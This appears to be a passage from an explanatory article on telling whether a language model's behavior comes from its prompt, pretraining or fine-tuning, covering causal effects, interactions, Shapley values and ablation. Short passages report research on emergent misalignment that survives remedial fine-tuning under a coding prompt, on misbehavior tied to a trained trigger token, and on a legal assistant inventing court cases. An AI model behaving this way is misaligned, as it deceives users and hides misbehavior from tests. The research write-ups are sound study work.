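# How to Tell Whether a Language Model's Behavior Comes from the Prompt, Pretraining or Fine-Tuning

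## How the prompt, pretraining and fine-tuning shape a response

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. How a model responds to its input depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. Developers start with random values and use an algorithm to adjust them repeatedly on examples. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights further, using example responses, preferences or rewards. Post-training means all the fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into a released assistant. After that, the weights stay fixed, and the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it responds, varies from one response to the next.

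When a response contains something strange, such as an invented court case or a refusal to discuss a harmless topic, the cause may be the prompt, pretraining, fine-tuning, or two of them together. People look for the cause mainly so that they can fix the fault in the right place. UT Austin's lecture slides *How models are made* blame confusion between the stages for two kinds of over-promising, "just prompt it better" and "just train it". Identifying the cause also helps decide who should answer for a harmful response, since a user writes the question, the company running the service writes the standing instructions, and a developer (often a different company) chose the training data.

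### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text such as a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 50,257. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of alternatives. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

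The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response. In the standard notation, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also uses,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

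Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers nearly always use the sum on the right, the log-probability. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability (with natural logarithms) is about −2.4. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean the response is less likely. If an extra sentence in the prompt raises a response's log-probability from −40 to −35, that response has become $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely. Raw values are harder to compare across different responses, because length alone lowers the log-probability.

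Picking a token according to these probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous it is. The model gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is four times as likely at temperature 0.5. As $\tau$ approaches 0 the likeliest token wins every time.

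Sampling is the usual reason one prompt yields different responses, but responses often vary even at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued to "Queens, New York" and 8 to "New York City", and later tokens split them further. The differences came from the load on the server. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order of addition,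 all 1,000 responses were identical.

A response is one sample from a distribution, so when an investigator changes a word in the prompt and gets a different response, the difference may be due to chance alone.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model computes probabilities for the next token in a stretch of text from the corpus. The error, or loss, is the negative log-probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In his lecture slides, Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens and says that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more than they use.

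Most developers don't disclose what is in the corpus, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its model, along with the weights, in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Web pages make up 76.1% of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 0.04%. The proportions reflect the team's choices as well as what the web contains, because the team filtered out spam, removed duplicates, and included extra copies of documents that a quality classifier scored highly.

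The second stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo 3 team counts this stage as part of making the base model, but they deliberately included instructions and worked chains of reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A base model may therefore show some assistant-like behavior before fine-tuning in the usual sense begins, so its behavior may not reflect raw web text alone.

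Base training also takes most of the computing time. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, it took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, compared with about 9 days for post-training. Removing a fault at its source in the pretraining corpus therefore takes a lot of computing time.

### Fine-tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally count it only over the response tokens, so the model learns to produce such responses and is not penalized for failing to predict the user's words. Human annotators may write the examples, as the University of New Mexico's beginner guide *How language models are trained* (2026) describes, but now other models may write them too, so a phrase used by one company's assistant can come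 from another company's model. For the SFT data of Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of the model, Ettinger and colleagues took many prompts from real chatbot conversations and replaced old responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1.

Preference training uses comparisons. Each item has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. One way to use them is to train a separate reward model $r$, which gives a response a single score, so that

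$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big]\Big).$$

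Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a given shift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ affects the loss. The loss falls when the chosen response gains log-probability relative to the rejected one. This can happen even if the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected one's log-probability drops further.

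The model therefore learns from the difference between the two responses, and the Olmo 3 experiments support this. The team made many of their pairs by taking the chosen response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family (Qwen3 0.6B). When they fine-tuned a development version of the reasoning model on the chosen responses alone, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The pairs can also teach differences that nobody intended. Large models tend to write longer responses than small ones, so the pairs taught length along with quality, and for the Instruct model's chat data the team had to limit the gap between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. Someone investigating why an assistant is long-winded could miss this cause by reading only the chosen responses, since each may seem reasonable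 on its own.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the developers supply prompts and a way of scoring, and the model generates the responses itself. For mathematics in Olmo 3, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code it runs tests, and for open-ended chat another language model awards a score between 0 and 1. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and computes for each response an advantage,

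$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j).$$

Suppose one response in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25, so the update makes the tokens of the correct response more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the group contributes nothing to the update. The model generates the texts used in these updates during training, so unless the developer kept them, an investigator can examine only the prompts and the scoring rules.

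All these stages change the weights. The amounts of data differ enormously, as the figures for Olmo 3 Instruct show.

| Stage | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected text, instructions, reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Mix including long documents | 50 or 100 billion tokens, by model size |
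| SFT | Prompts with example responses | 2,152,112 prompts |
| DPO | Prompts with a chosen and a rejected response | 259,922 prompts |
| RL | Prompts with a scoring rule | 171,950 prompts |

Small amounts of post-training data can have large effects. The UT Austin slides cite OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the responses of InstructGPT, a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, at least on the kinds of prompts OpenAI tested.

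The table also simplifies how models are trained. Ettinger and colleagues started the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think rather than from the base model, because in trials this raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8. More than two million examples that aren't in the Instruct data therefore helped shape the Instruct model's weights. The order of stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, including OLMo 2, which went through SFT, DPO and then RL; the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, which went through SFT, RL, DPO and then a final alignment stage; and a version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT.

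### The prompt

The prompt changes the model's activations but not its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce its next-token probabilities, and they affect only the current response. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, software has usually copied notes from it into the new prompt.

A model can use a fact from after the end of its training if the prompt supplies it, for example in a news article. The UT Austin slides' conclusion that prompts change what a model does but "never what it knows" is therefore a little too strong. The model won't have the fact in the next request, though, unless someone supplies it again.

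Users often see only part of the prompt. It can contain:

- the system prompt, in which the company running the model places its instructions ahead of the user's messages;
- the user's current message;
- earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own responses;
- retrieved text, such as web pages, search results or the output of a software tool.

The software joins these into one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins and its source. In Olmo 3 Instruct, the system prompt includes descriptions of the available tools, and the tools' output has its own role, separate from the user's. The markers matter because instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that those with a higher authority level take priority. A model follows such a ranking only as far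 as its training has prepared it to, so even a system prompt's effect depends partly on fine-tuning. Causes that work only in combination like this are called interactions.

### One request, two versions of a model

The University of New Mexico gave the same requests to the base and post-trained Instruct versions of Ministral-3-8B, a small model by the French company Mistral. One request was "List three causes of World War I." The base model continued it as a page from a homework-help website, with the names of the users who had asked and replied, a date in November 2013 and a heading for answers, but it never gave a cause of the war. This is quite a plausible continuation, since lines like that request do appear on such pages. The Instruct model's responses to the test requests had headings, bold type and numbered lists that the prompts hadn't asked for. The university attributes that formatting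 to example responses and to raters who preferred it.

Base models often produce the information a user would want. Lambert's slides show Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much larger model by Meta, continuing the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The model could produce the fact without post-training, but it lacked the tendency to answer the question and stop.

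The Ministral comparison changed both the weights and the prompt, because the university gave the base model the bare request but wrapped the Instruct model's request in conversation markers. The contrast is surely too large for the markers alone to explain, but we couldn't be so confident with subtler behaviors.

### Checkpoints, and what outsiders can obtain

Comparisons of this kind need checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. The released base model and the finished assistant are both checkpoints, and developers save many more during training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study that reran later stages of OLMo 2's training, saved one every 1,000 updates during midtraining and SFT, every 500 during DPO and every 200 steps during RL. Each stage starts from the final weights of the one before, so a researcher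 can give successive checkpoints the same prompt and see where a behavior first appears. A few developers publish the checkpoints needed for this. The *Olmo 3* release includes all intermediate checkpoints of the base model, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with public checkpoints from every major stage.

Developers of the best-known assistants disclose much less about their training data. In its system card (a report published with a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says that it collected web data between March 2024 and July 2026 and that its crawlers may reach most forms of publicly available online data. These descriptions are too general for anyone to check whether the training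 data included a particular document.

Safety classifiers can also affect a response, independently of training and the user's wording. According to the same system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind additional classifiers, which are programs that screen for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On tests where these classifiers trigger, Fable 5 scores about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a different model. It is therefore worth checking which model produced a response before attributing the response to a stage of training.

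## Stating the question so that it can be answered

To answer "How much of this response came from the prompt?", an investigator must first decide which behavior to measure, what input would have replaced the prompt, and what to hold constant. People tend to skip these decisions and name whichever cause acted last. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a light switch. Flipping it looks like the whole cause of the light because the wiring and power were already in place. Similarly, a prompt reaches a model whose weights are already fixed, and it is easy to change, so people tend to credit or blame it for the response.

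### The effect of a cause

The usual definition of a causal effect compares two outcomes. Let $Y(1)$ be the outcome with the cause present and $Y(0)$ the outcome with the cause absent or replaced. The effect is

$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0).$$

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training. $Y(1)$ is what the finished model does, and $Y(0)$ is what it would have done if the updates from one stage had never happened. Only the finished model exists, so $Y(0)$ is a counterfactual that researchers have to estimate or produce by experiment. Anyone who can run the model can test a prompt by running it again without the suspect sentence, but testing a training stage may mean training another model.

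The outcome $Y$ can be the log-probability of one exact response or the rate at which some kind of response occurs. These can give different results. For example, a sentence in the prompt might make one exact wording of a refusal much more likely without making the model refuse more often.

The alternative matters just as much. An investigator can delete a system prompt, replace it with a neutral one, or replace it with one that gives the opposite instruction, and each choice gives a different $Y(0)$. If the investigator compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, the measured effect includes everything the model learned from the fine-tuning examples, even how to take turns in a conversation. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned for just as long on other conversations comes closer to isolating the effect of what was peculiar to the suspect examples.

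Holding other things constant is hard when the cause is an early stage of training, because that stage affects the later ones. A model that skipped SFT, for example, would write different responses during reinforcement learning and so receive different updates. An investigator who keeps the prompts and scoring rules the same will count those differences as part of SFT's effect, while one who reuses the original responses will leave them out.

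### A worked example

Suppose a company's legal assistant sometimes cites court cases that do not exist. The company suspects both the system prompt, which demands a precedent for every claim, and the fine-tuning. It samples many responses from the base model and the fine-tuned model, each with a neutral prompt and with the suspect one, and counts the responses that cite an invented case.

| | Neutral prompt | Suspect prompt |
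|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned model | 6% | 60% |

Together the two causes raise the rate by 58 percentage points, from 2% to 60%. If we add the prompt first, it contributes 8 points (from 2% to 10%), and fine-tuning then contributes 50. If we add fine-tuning first, it contributes 4 points (from 2% to 6%), and the prompt then contributes 54. So the company could truthfully report that the prompt adds either 8 points or 54.

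The gap between those figures is the interaction. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula that medical researchers use when they test two treatments at once. If $p_{11}$ is the rate with both causes, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the rates with one alone, and $p_{00}$ the rate with neither, the interaction is

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = 60 - 10 - 6 + 2 = 46 \text{ points}.$$

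Most of the 58 points therefore appear only when the prompt and the fine-tuning are both present.

The company would need a fair number of samples to fill in the table. With 100 responses per cell, the difference between 2% and 6% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 per cell, the standard error is a little under 1 point. The interaction is large enough to detect with 100 per cell.

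### Shapley values

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is called a Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley. For $n$ causes,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{causes before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{causes before } i)\big],$$

where $v$ is the outcome with a given set of causes present. In the example the prompt gets $(8 + 54)/2 = 31$ points and fine-tuning gets $(4 + 50)/2 = 27$. These add up to 58, which is the method's main attraction.

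They add up because the formula splits the interaction in half. The prompt gets its 8 points plus 23, and fine-tuning gets its 4 points plus 23. The four rates give no reason to think that half is the right share. The geneticist Lewontin (2006) makes this objection in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, using the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But when one man does all the laying and his partner prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar makes no sense as a measure of who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single event each one caused.

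The Shapley value is also a poor guide to fixing the fault. Replacing the prompt in the released assistant would lower the rate by 54 points, and going back to the base model while keeping the prompt would lower it by 50. Both drops are much larger than the Shapley values of 31 and 27. Shapley values are more useful for ranking many causes when there are too many combinations to examine one by one.

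An investigator can recover some of the lost detail by holding one cause fixed. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measures the effects of adjectives in prompts, does this with conditional Shapley values. It recalculates one adjective's value with another always present and compares the result with the original. In the court-case example, the prompt's Shapley value is 31, and it rises to 54 when the fine-tuning is always present. The difference of 23 is half the interaction.

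Percentages of blame have a similar problem, because they can add up to more than 100%. Removing the prompt would eliminate 54 of every 60 bad responses, or 90%, and undoing the fine-tuning would eliminate 50, or 83%. The total is 173% because most of the bad responses needed both causes. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, shows how often public health researchers force such figures to total 100%. Her examples include phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that is 100% genetic and 100% environmental because it leads to intellectual disability only when the diet contains phenylalanine. *The causal pie model* paraphrases Rothman's account of a household lamp, which has "500% causality" because it needs a bulb, wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source.

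Testing every combination also takes many runs. Two causes need 4 cells, and $n$ causes need $2^n$. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) studies five changes to the way small language models are built and trained, which would need 32 configurations. It uses a balanced selection of 16, each trained with two random seeds, so that several comparisons can share the same runs. The drawback is that some effects can't be told apart in the selected runs, a problem known as aliasing. The largest gains mostly combined, though smaller interactions also appeared with both seeds. Interactions as large as the one in the court-case example therefore don't always occur, and researchers have to check for them.

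### How the scale changes the interaction

The 46 points are an interaction on the difference scale. On a ratio scale, the suspect prompt multiplies the base model's rate by 5 and fine-tuning multiplies it by 3. If the two effects multiplied, the rate with both would be $2\% \times 5 \times 3 = 30\%$. The actual rate is 60%, so the interaction is a factor of 2. If we use odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of probabilities $p$, the same four rates give an interaction factor of about 4.3.

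An interaction can disappear when the scale changes. In an example from *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. Both groups gain 5, so there is no interaction on the difference scale. There is one on the ratio scale, because the outcome doubles in the first group and rises by only a third in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of these scales. A claim that a prompt and a training stage "interact" therefore means little without a stated scale.

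A company that wants to know how many invented cases it would avoid should use differences, since differences measure how many responses are affected. Researchers who work with log-probabilities are in effect using ratios. On the log scale, the court-case interaction is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which looks modest even though the interaction accounts for most of the invented cases.

### Interactions in real models

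As in the invented table, a real prompt can have little effect until fine-tuning makes the model respond to it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model a made-up token during midtraining and tried to confine later misbehavior to prompts containing it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice. They tested four system prompts, none of which contained the token. One was "You are an AI assistant", and the others added that the assistant was in quarantine, sandbox or simulation mode. Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, all four prompts gave the same rates of misbehavior, 0% on one set of questions and 2% on another. Afterwards, the rates depended on the prompt. Someone who had tested the prompts only before this fine-tuning would have concluded that they were harmless.

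A test under one ordinary prompt can mislead in the same way about fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code. One remedy is further fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses. After 10,000 of these, a model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it still misbehaved under a system prompt related to coding. The proposed explanation is that bad examples teach the model both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to features of the training text, such as a code template. The remedy reduces the general tendency but can leave the others in place. The bad examples therefore seem to have no remaining effect if $Y$ is the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions, even though their effect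 is still measurable under the coding prompt.

The effect of one factor sometimes changes direction when another factor changes. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) crosses two prompt languages with two response languages, English and Norwegian, using five models and about 1,350 responses. With an English prompt, Norwegian responses were about 224 words shorter than English ones. The study's statistical model has an interaction of about 301 words in the other direction, which implies that with a Norwegian prompt, Norwegian responses were about 76 words longer than English ones. Averaging the two effects, as a Shapley value does, would give a reduction of 74 words and hide the reversal.

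### Why nobody can switch pretraining off

The same subtraction is of little use for pretraining as a whole. A model with random weights spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary the size of GPT-3's, any given ten-token response would have a log-probability of about −108. Comparing against that baseline would attribute nearly all of any fluent response to pretraining, whether the response names the right capital or invents a court case.

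Adding pretraining to the list of causes also changes the shares of the other causes. Suppose the legal assistant never produces a recognizable citation without pretraining, so every combination that lacks pretraining scores zero. The Shapley values for the full 60% are then about 23 points for pretraining, 19 for the prompt and 17 for fine-tuning. The prompt's value has fallen from 31 to 19, although none of the four measured rates has changed.

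A more useful question is what the model would have done if it had been pretrained on a different corpus. To find out whether legal blogs taught the model to invent cases, a developer could pretrain one model with the blogs and one without, then fine-tune and prompt both in the same way. The developer would also have to decide whether to replace the missing text. If they don't, the second model trains on less text. If they replace the blogs with court judgments, the experiment measures the effect of the swap, which may be larger than the effect of removing the blogs alone.

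Pretraining a full-size model twice is usually too expensive. Researchers can use smaller models instead, though a small model may not learn the behavior in question. They can also change the midtraining text, as in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, or use influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without having to retrain the model. Each of these methods measures what particular text contributed, given the rest of the model's pretraining.

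### Effects and shares of variance

Some studies report that prompts "explain" a certain percentage of a model's behavior. These percentages usually describe differences among many responses, not what caused any one response.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, provide a good example. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 samples of each, making 12,000 responses. A program scored the ideas for originality, and the researchers also counted them. They modeled the score from model $m$, prompt $p$ and repetition $r$ as

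$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_p$ are the deviations that go with the model and the prompt, $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is their interaction, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is what still varies when the same model gets the same prompt again. The share of each term is its variance divided by the total.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
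|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Model and prompt interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The 4% for number of ideas depends on which prompts the researchers tested. None of them asked for a particular number, and one that asked for exactly five would probably have raised the figure a good deal, so the 4% doesn't show that prompts have little power over the number of ideas. The 36% for originality depends on the selection too. Four of the ten prompts were minor edits of the baseline, such as typing errors or a different order of information, and they scored about the same as the baseline for originality. If the researchers had tested only those, the prompt's share would have been far smaller.

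The choice of prompts also affects how much the models seem to differ. When the prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, the variance between models was 0.112, compared with 0.037 for the baseline prompt. Lewontin calls the analysis of variance a local analysis because its result depends on which cases are in the population. He was writing about genes and environments, but the algebra is the same for models and prompts.

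The two kinds of answer can differ greatly, because a cause that is always present explains none of the variation, even if its effect is large. In the court-case example, suppose the company analyzes a month of conversations with its released assistant. Fine-tuning adds 50 points to the rate when the suspect prompt is present, but it accounts for none of the variance because every response comes from the fine-tuned model. If every conversation also used that prompt, the prompt's share would be zero too.

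### What each level of access allows

Which of these quantities an investigator can measure depends on what the developer has released.

| Access | What the investigator can change | What this can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The user's messages | Effects of those messages on the finished assistant |
| Weights, including the base model's | The whole prompt and the choice of checkpoint | All four cells of a two-by-two table, and exact log-probabilities |
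| Weights and training data | Also the data, by retraining | Effects of chosen documents or examples |
| Full training records | Also the updates, one by one | Estimated effects of whole stages |

An outsider with chat access can at most vary the wording and draw many samples. In the court-case example, this could reveal the difference between 6% and 60% if the outsider could supply the suspect instruction, but it could never reveal the 2% or the 10%. Comparing one company's assistant with another's doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Haase and colleagues point out that "model" in their own study includes the architecture, training data, alignment training, default settings, system prompts and the servers that run it.

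With access to the weights, an investigator can see the full prompt and compute the probability of any response. Some developers release only the finished assistant, which leaves the base-model row of the table empty. When both versions are available, comparing them shows the combined effect of all post-training. Separating the effects of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning requires the intermediate checkpoints.

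An investigator with access to the training data can search it for text that may have led to a response and run a retraining test, which means training the model again without the suspected examples. Retraining is practical for a small fine-tuning set but very expensive for a pretraining corpus. Finding a similar passage in the corpus doesn't prove that it caused the response, since the model might have responded the same way without it.

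Full records would include the order of the training batches, the learning rates and the internal state of the training algorithm at each step. Zhang and colleagues can use these to estimate, without retraining, the effect of skipping a stage, most reliably for late stages. They have tested this on small models, but whether it works on large ones is still unknown. Where a developer has kept only the main checkpoints, Zhang and colleagues suggest reconstructing the path between them, which adds a further approximation.

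## Measuring what the prompt contributed

To test whether part of a prompt affects the response, an investigator samples several responses to the original prompt, removes or replaces that part, samples again with the same model and settings, and compares the two sets. Removing a part is called ablation. xAI used ablation to find which lines in its chatbot Grok's system prompt had led to offensive posts.

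Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, show the procedure on a word problem. Kalinda adds 4 pieces a minute to a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle, her mother adds half as many, and the model must work out how many hours they need. The prompt ends with a request for a smaller number than the calculation gives. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored that request and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples. The researchers then removed three components of the prompt in turn and took five more samples each time.

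| Component removed | Five answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The request for hours clearly mattered, since without it the model usually gave the time in minutes. The 20% is harder to interpret. Without the number of pieces or the speeds, the model had nothing to calculate, so it gave a small number of hours, usually 1. This matched the original answer by coincidence, so the 20% understates how much the original calculation depended on those figures. Replacing the figures would have been a better test, because a model that does the arithmetic would answer 2 if given 720 pieces instead of 360.

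Five samples are also too few to estimate these rates precisely. One change in five is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 72%, and no changes in five with a rate as high as 52%. The table therefore can't show that the speeds mattered more than the final instruction. In another of the researchers' examples, two of five programs used an explicit loop before an edit to the prompt, and all five did afterward. The researchers count this as a change because the most common result was different after the edit. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in six.

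### How many samples to take

The number of samples needed depends on how much the behavior varies when the same model is given the same prompt repeatedly. In Haase and colleagues' study of creative tasks, this variation accounted for about a tenth of the variance in originality but a third of the variance in the number of ideas.

Their results allow a rough estimate of how much sampling noise affects a comparison of two prompts. If an investigator counts the ideas in one response to each prompt from the same model, on average about 69% of the squared difference between the two counts would be noise, because the prompt and its interaction with the model together account for less than half as much of the variance as sampling does. With 20 responses to each prompt, the noise would fall to about 10%. For originality, which depends much more on the prompt, it would be only about 18% even with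 single responses.

The shares in that study are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the prompt's share of the variance in originality runs from 35.82% to 37.14%, but Haase and colleagues computed it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt. They kept the same ten prompts and twelve models throughout, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing them. The choice of models matters a good deal. Gemini 3 Pro listed 13.7 ideas on average, while Qwen 3 235B listed 48.3. If the models had listed more similar numbers of ideas, the model's share of the variance in that number would have been smaller and the other shares larger.

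### Edits that should make no difference

Removing words from a prompt can also change the response because the edit disturbed the prompt, regardless of what the words meant. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Brittlebench* with edits that preserve a question's meaning and correct answer, such as typos, extra spaces, stray characters around the prompt, and paraphrases. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the fall in accuracy under the worst edit of each kind. Typos and other word-level edits lowered accuracy by between 6.5 and 9.4 percentage points on average. Paraphrases lowered it by at most 1.2 points for seven of the models and by 5.7 for GPT-5. Stray characters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by nearly 22 points. A single edit changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

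An ablation that leaves a stray line break or half a sentence behind could lower accuracy by several points for reasons unrelated to the content removed. To control for this, the investigator can make a harmless edit of about the same size elsewhere in the prompt, or paraphrase the sentence being tested, and check whether removing that sentence changes the response more than the control edit does.

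Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbors. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, give the example of a text that mentions John in Boston, then Charlie in New York, then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If we delete the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. An investigator can avoid this by replacing "he" with "Charlie" in every version of the prompt.

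Romanou and colleagues also report what share of the variance comes from wording. They score each answer $Y$ as 1 or 0 and split its variance into a part between questions and a part within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big],$$

where $D$ is the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten versions, another in none, and a third in five. The total variance is 0.25. The variance within questions averages 0.083, so wording accounts for a third of the total.

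For real models the share reached about half. This is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version only once and sampling may have changed some answers. The result is compatible with the finding by Haase and colleagues that minor edits barely affected originality. They averaged the originality of many ideas and included differences between models in the total, whereas this study measured whether answers to test questions were correct, within a single model.

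### Leave-one-out scores

For a long prompt, the investigator has to repeat the ablation for each part. Scoring the parts of a prompt by how much each contributed to a response is called context attribution. The simplest score is leave-one-out. With access to the weights there is no need to sample new responses, because the model can compute the probability of the original response $y$ under each shortened prompt. The score of part $i$ is

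$$s_i = \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without that part. Each score takes one model call, meaning one run of the model over the shortened prompt and the response. A document of 98 sentences needs 98 calls, plus one for the full prompt.

Leave-one-out fails when either of two parts of the prompt is enough to produce the behavior by itself. Suppose the system prompt of the legal assistant in the previous section demands a precedent in two differently worded sentences. With both sentences, 60% of responses cite an invented case. The rate is 58% with either sentence alone and 6% with neither. Removing one sentence lowers the rate by only 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 54, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much. Real prompts often contain this kind of repetition, since search results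 tend to repeat one another and companies often state important instructions more than once.

### Random ablations and ContextCite

Removing several parts of the prompt at once can reveal causes that leave-one-out misses. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, creates several random versions of the prompt, keeping each sentence with probability one half. It scores the original response under each version, then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which sentences were present.

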